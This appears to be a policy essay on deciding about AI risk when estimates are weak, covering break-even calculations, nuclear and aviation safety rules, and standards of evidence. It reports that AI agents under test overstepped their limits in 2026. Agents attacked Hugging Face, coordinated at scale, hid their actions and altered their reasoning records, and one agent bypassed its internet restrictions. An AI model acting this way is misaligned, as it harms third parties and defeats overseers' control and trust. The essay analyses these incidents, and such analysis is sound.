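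The judgement about OpenAI's oversight holds up worst. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company found on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public, that its agents had probably carried it out. METR had given its opinion cautiously and based it partly on how OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the system, which is a different setting from a cyber test. Even so, a company that catches minor misbehaviour may miss something worse, and the assumption that it would catch both had supported a favourable view of OpenAI only weeks earlier.

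SaferAI's models were about people misusing AI, so it would be unfair to call the missing scenario a mistake, but it is a clear example of the coverage problem. The numerical models had no line for an AI developer's own tests, so a reader who took their total as the whole risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks would have put the risk of this kind of event at zero. The less mathematical documents did better. Brundage and colleagues wanted audits to cover systems used only inside a company, and California's law already listed cyberattacks by AI systems without meaningful human oversight. A list of risks can cover more than a numerical model because its items don't need numbers.

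OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic said its systems were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions. The version with the least protection was therefore attempting the most dangerous tasks. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, said that published evaluations "maybe have not been representative" of where the systems were actually used. He thought the missing safeguards might have contributed to some of the incidents but did not point to a particular case. If he is right, a company could have strong evidence that its public product is safe and still know little about the risk from its own testing.

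The July attack also shows the danger of assuming that agents act independently. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined in. If each agent had a separate 1% chance of joining, about 12 would have joined, and 700 would have been practically impossible. An analyst who multiplied small probabilities for each agent would have reached a falsely reassuring answer, because the agents influenced one another. The same mistake would be smaller in a model of human criminals, since gangs rarely coordinate on that scale.

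The disclosures describe breaches of five companies by AI systems under test, so analysts can now start from a count instead of a guess when they estimate how often such breaches happen. The count is another lower bound, because it includes only breaches that somebody noticed and disclosed. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the tests behind Anthropic's three cases went back as far as April, so a breach may have stayed out of public view for months. The count also doesn't measure how bad a future breach could be, and five breaches with limited damage are weak evidence about the chance of a disastrous one.

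Finding out what happened was difficult even afterwards. Chan's colleague Sam Manning said that the agents in the Hugging Face case had tried to hide what they had done and alter the records of their reasoning. According to METR, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, too many for a few people to read closely. Chan described the AI tools that investigators used to review the records as "super, super unreliable". An auditor trying to rule out a hidden problem would have to review the same records with the same tools.

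## Deciding when the estimates are weak

Officials and executives have to make decisions about AI systems while the evidence is still coming in. In July 2026, 40 scientists on a panel that the UN General Assembly had set up in 2025 called this the evidence dilemma in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, they wrote, but it might arrive too late to use.

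In February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had warned that a government that acts too early can entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired that report and co-chairs the UN panel, so the two documents aren't fully independent.

Some developers accept the dilemma too. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers warn that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but conclude that waiting for certainty is not viable when the harm would be severe. They therefore work on some risks now and put off others until there is more evidence about the abilities involved. They also observe that AI abilities don't usually jump sharply when developers increase inputs steadily. That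 would make putting off a risk much safer, but GPT-6 Astra's sudden success on AISI's hardest simulated network is a reason to doubt it.

The UN panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It recommends more realistic tests, better methods for looking inside AI systems, and monitoring after release. These would produce evidence sooner, but an official who has to decide this month still needs a way to decide with the evidence available now.

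### What a delay has to achieve

Suppose a government can delay a new AI system at a cost of one billion dollars, and it fears a catastrophe that would do a trillion dollars of damage. On average, the delay pays for itself if

reduction in probability × $1 trillion > $1 billion

The delay therefore has to cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points to justify its cost. Cutting it from 0.5% to 0.3% would be worth two billion dollars, twice the cost, but cutting it to 0.45% would be worth only half a billion.

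If the experts' estimates of the reduction run from 0.001 to 1 percentage point, the delay is worth between ten million and ten billion dollars. The break-even point lies within that range, so the estimates don't settle whether the delay is worth its cost.

Averaging doesn't help much, because the decision then depends on the highest estimate, which often has the least evidence behind it. If the true figure is equally likely to lie in each factor of ten within the range, there is only a one-in-three chance that the delay is worthwhile. The median reduction, about 0.03 points, is too small to justify the delay, but the average, about 0.145 points, is large enough because a few high values pull it up. If the top of the range were 0.5 points instead of 1, the average would fall to 0.08 and the delay would no longer be worthwhile.

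With the same numbers, a study that revealed the true reduction before the government had to decide would be worth about $520 million on average, because the government could skip the delay in the two cases out of three where it would be a waste. If the study finished after the catastrophe, it would be worth nothing for this decision.

The calculation depends on how much the delay reduces the risk, but public arguments are usually about how large the risk is. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% and the delay removes a twentieth of it, the risk falls by only 0.05 percentage points. This distinction matters most when a single company delays. In an October 2026 Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper expects most of the threat of AI-enabled terrorism to come from open-weight systems and from closed systems with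 poor safeguards. He thinks open-weight systems might match the summer's leading closed systems at hacking by around Christmas. If he is right, a delay by one careful company would give defenders a few months but remove little of the total risk. A delay by every developer would reduce the risk more, but it would also cost more.

The trillion dollars is also partly a value judgement. At the value American regulators place on preventing a death, a million deaths would count as ten trillion dollars, and the delay would then break even at 0.01 points.

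### Rules that need no precise probability

Engineers in nuclear power and aviation calculate probabilities, but they also use four kinds of rule that work when nobody knows the exact odds.

| Rule | Nuclear power | Aviation | A version for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed requirement | The reactor must withstand a sudden loss of cooling water | A large aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Systems in training get no internet access |
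| Safety margin | Analysts assume the worst starting conditions, slow operators and an extra equipment failure | New designs with little data get extra margin | Safeguards start at a test score well below the dangerous one |
| Burden of proof | The operator shows that the plant is safe | The manufacturer shows that the aircraft complies | The developer shows that the system lacks an ability or that the safeguards hold |
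| Reversible step | Regulators can shut a reactor down | Regulators can ground a type of aircraft | The company releases a system to a few users and can withdraw it |

**Fixed requirements** give a pass or a fail. Touzet and colleagues describe how a nuclear regulator lists severe accidents in advance and requires the operator to show that the plant would survive each one, regardless of how likely it is. The guarantee covers only the accidents on the list. This kind of analysis had struggled to predict an accident like Three Mile Island, after which the industry made much more use of probabilistic models. Aviation also added probabilities to its fixed rules, from the late 1990s, because complying with the rules had not prevented accidents that grew out of interactions between people, procedures and machines.

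**Safety margins** protect against errors that nobody has identified. If a reactor can cope with a burst pipe, a failed pump and a slow operator at once, it can probably cope with a burst pipe and some unknown fault. Margins always have a drawback. For AI, an early trigger means that a company restricts some harmless systems.

**The burden of proof** matters when the evidence is inconclusive, which in AI is most of the time. Suppose a system fails a dangerous task 100 times, but the testers may have prompted it badly. The system can be released if a regulator has to prove that it is dangerous, but not if the developer has to prove that it is safe. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of Bengio's report, describes both approaches. Some policies add safeguards when new evidence of danger appears, and others require evidence of safety before release.

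Nobody can prove that a general-purpose AI system is harmless in every possible use, so a regulator who required such proof would block every such system. Someone therefore has to decide how much evidence is enough and whether a developer has supplied it. The United Nations panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable systems, and that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share.

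**Reversible steps** limit the damage from a wrong decision. Aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes, and the FAA let it fly again 20 months later. If the billion-dollar delay lasts a year and its cost builds up evenly, a one-month delay that the government can renew risks only about $83 million at a time. The government can end the delay as soon as a study shows that the danger is small. Nobody can take back an open-weight system once it is published. Laws are also harder to undo than pauses, which is one reason Bengio and colleagues worry about entrenching bad ones.

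### Why hard guarantees are difficult for AI

Touzet and colleagues argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that regulators should demand guarantees against them, as other industries do. Guarantees in other industries don't bring the probability to zero, since a reactor that passes every test can still have an accident that nobody listed. But AI developers can't yet offer even this limited guarantee. When the UN panel's findings came out, Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its abilities grow, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*.

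The worst accidents are harder to list for a general-purpose AI system than for a reactor. A reactor does one job in one place, so engineers can agree on which accidents it should survive. People use a general-purpose AI system for almost anything, and it may have abilities that its developer hasn't noticed. Developers also can't test an AI system part by part, the way engineers test a reactor's pumps. Some of the worst cases, such as a system escaping human control, can't be tested directly.

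AI systems, unlike pipes, can also find ways around a rule. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got past the restrictions on its internet access during training. Guarantees about a system's surroundings, such as the absence of any network connection, are probably easier to make than guarantees about its behaviour, but a company can't sell a system that it keeps disconnected from everything.

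Touzet and colleagues want more research on AI systems whose safety developers could prove mathematically, and on methods for understanding existing systems. In the meantime, regulators could be much stricter, as the US Navy is with submarines. Its safety programme, SUBSAFE, certifies a vessel only on verifiable evidence, such as measurements and tests, not on probability estimates. Engineers use such estimates selectively for new technology with no track record, such as lithium-ion batteries. By that standard, most of the evidence on catastrophic AI risk could inform design choices but not certification.

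### How much evidence to demand

Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests AI systems, is very worried about extinction from AI and disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger, but has some sympathy for their objection to using extinction probabilities in policy. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) compares science to a court, which throws out rumours even when they contain useful information. Scientists also follow strict rules, such as registering a study in advance and having others repeat it. These rules make science slower than the most far-sighted individuals, but they let people with different starting beliefs agree on the facts. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and Cotra reckons that scientists took about 80 more years to reach a consensus.

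She still defends the rules because, if policymakers loosened them, she would expect vaccine bans and other destructive policies long before well-designed AI regulation.

Cotra worries that the same rules are too slow for AI. In 2025 METR published a randomised trial in which AI tools from early that year seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When her colleagues tried to study tools from late 2025, people dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on because they didn't want to risk having to work without AI, so the experiment couldn't measure how the effect had changed. She still thinks scientists could agree on enough to support serious technical standards in time, because rapid progress also gives them more to study.

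That seems more plausible for hacking than for biology. AISI measured large gains in hacking ability within months. Evidence of real incidents also came quickly. The disclosures of July 2026 covered a handful of companies, and by October the Harvard Gazette was reporting that agents from four developers had breached hundreds of corporate and government systems that year. But some of that evidence was harm that had already happened. In biology, the results of the best laboratory trial were already out of date when they were published.

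Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, are more suspicious of demands for evidence. They describe a "deny and delay" strategy from the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which companies funded biased research, stressed disagreement among scientists, and called for more study before anyone acted. To show that similar language appears in the AI debate, they ask readers to guess the sources of three quotations, which come from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter by American legislators about an AI bill.

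The resemblance is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it doesn't show that the legislators were wrong, because sometimes the evidence is too weak. Casper and colleagues make a better argument, which is about how the evidence is produced. Developers choose what to disclose, and lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers that could come up in court. Rare disasters also leave no record before the first one. For example, the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986.

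Casper and colleagues' remedy is process regulation, which limits how developers work, for example by requiring them to register a system, assess its risks or report incidents. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do, for example by banning a certain use. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those produce the missing evidence. In the break-even example, a process rule is a cheap way to get the study that was worth $520 million.

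They list 15 such measures. When they compared six countries and the European Union in February 2025, none fully required independent outside risk assessments, though the European Union, China and South Korea partly did. They answer the complaint that the measures would burden developers by saying that the largest companies have already promised many of them. They answer the complaint that the measures would lead to stricter laws by saying that this would happen only if the new information persuaded people. The second answer is convincing, but process rules can also fail by producing paperwork that nobody learns from. Somebody also has to interpret what companies submit. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on American AI policy, describes the danger of "information capture", in which companies use the volume and complexity of their information to gain control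 over a regulator's decisions.

California tried both approaches. In September 2024 its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter AI bill, SB 1047, and said that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. He then asked a group of academics for advice. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, counted simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened. They recommended more disclosure, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluation and a system for reporting incidents. SB 53, which became law a year after the veto, is mostly process regulation.

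Rishi Bommasani was also the first author of an earlier article that Casper and colleagues criticised, partly because five of its 17 authors had industry ties it didn't disclose. The two groups nevertheless ended up recommending many of the same measures, though they still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it goes further.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes a code for researchers. Navaie argues that the evidence for a safety claim should be stronger when a mistake would be more severe and harder to reverse, and that reviewers should examine every such claim as though it were false. The code has eight principles, including independent verification, and a scoring guide for conferences, funders and laboratories. Researchers could disclose sensitive details at different levels instead of publishing everything. The code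 would make the evidence for a claim easier to check, but it would not certify that any AI system is safe.

In a pilot study of ten AI alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main result. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie also did all the scoring himself, and a new paper can't cite a replication that nobody has done yet, so the result probably makes the field look worse than it is. Even so, outside checks seem to be rare in work that is supposed to support safety claims.

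Gupta and colleagues want stronger evidence before researchers claim that an AI system is misaligned, and Navaie wants stronger evidence before researchers claim that one is safe. If a field adopted both standards, the evidence on many systems would meet neither, and decisions about those systems would depend on who has the burden of proof.

### OpenAI's pauses and a withheld system

OpenAI stopped or held back work several times in 2026. In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest systems for release (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September it paused other training of its most capable systems, and any testing or use that let them operate tools. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes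 that pause to an agent getting past its internet restrictions on 20 September.

Days later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the system did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The reported reasons for all three decisions were incidents and test results, with no estimate of the probability of catastrophe. A break-even calculation would have been little use, since nobody could have said how much a two-week pause reduced the risk. OpenAI instead acted on a warning sign and chose reversible steps. That was quick and a sensible way to act on weak estimates, but the first pause came only after the agents had attacked another company.

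The evidence for resuming training was weaker than the evidence for pausing it. OpenAI resumed on 1 October, and outside testers soon found new vulnerabilities in its internal systems. A company would find it harder to restart too early if it announced in advance what would end a pause, such as a clean report from outside testers.

OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-6 Astra in September shows how little one good result can settle. The company built a new test, based on the Hugging Face attack, to see whether a system facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards of the public version, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. This is a large improvement on the behaviour that had just caused real damage. But OpenAI designed the test after seeing the failure, and the planned successor,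 GPT-6.1 Astra, had trouble staying within its scope in internal tests the same month, which may not have included this one.

Finding no misbehavior in testing also means little without the number of attempts. Testers would need about 3,000 runs without misbehavior to be 95% confident that a system misbehaves less than once in 1,000 tasks.

OpenAI held back the Astra line only briefly. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Outside developers and subscribers to several paid ChatGPT plans could use it. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It was also the company's first public system rated High for AI self-improvement, meaning it could speed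 up the development of new AI.

OpenAI responded to these ratings with wider monitoring and stricter filters for dangerous requests. Both could limit the damage if the system strays or somebody misuses it, but neither is evidence that it strays less often than GPT-6.1 Astra did. To judge that, outsiders would need results for both systems on the same test, and a limit OpenAI had set before running it.
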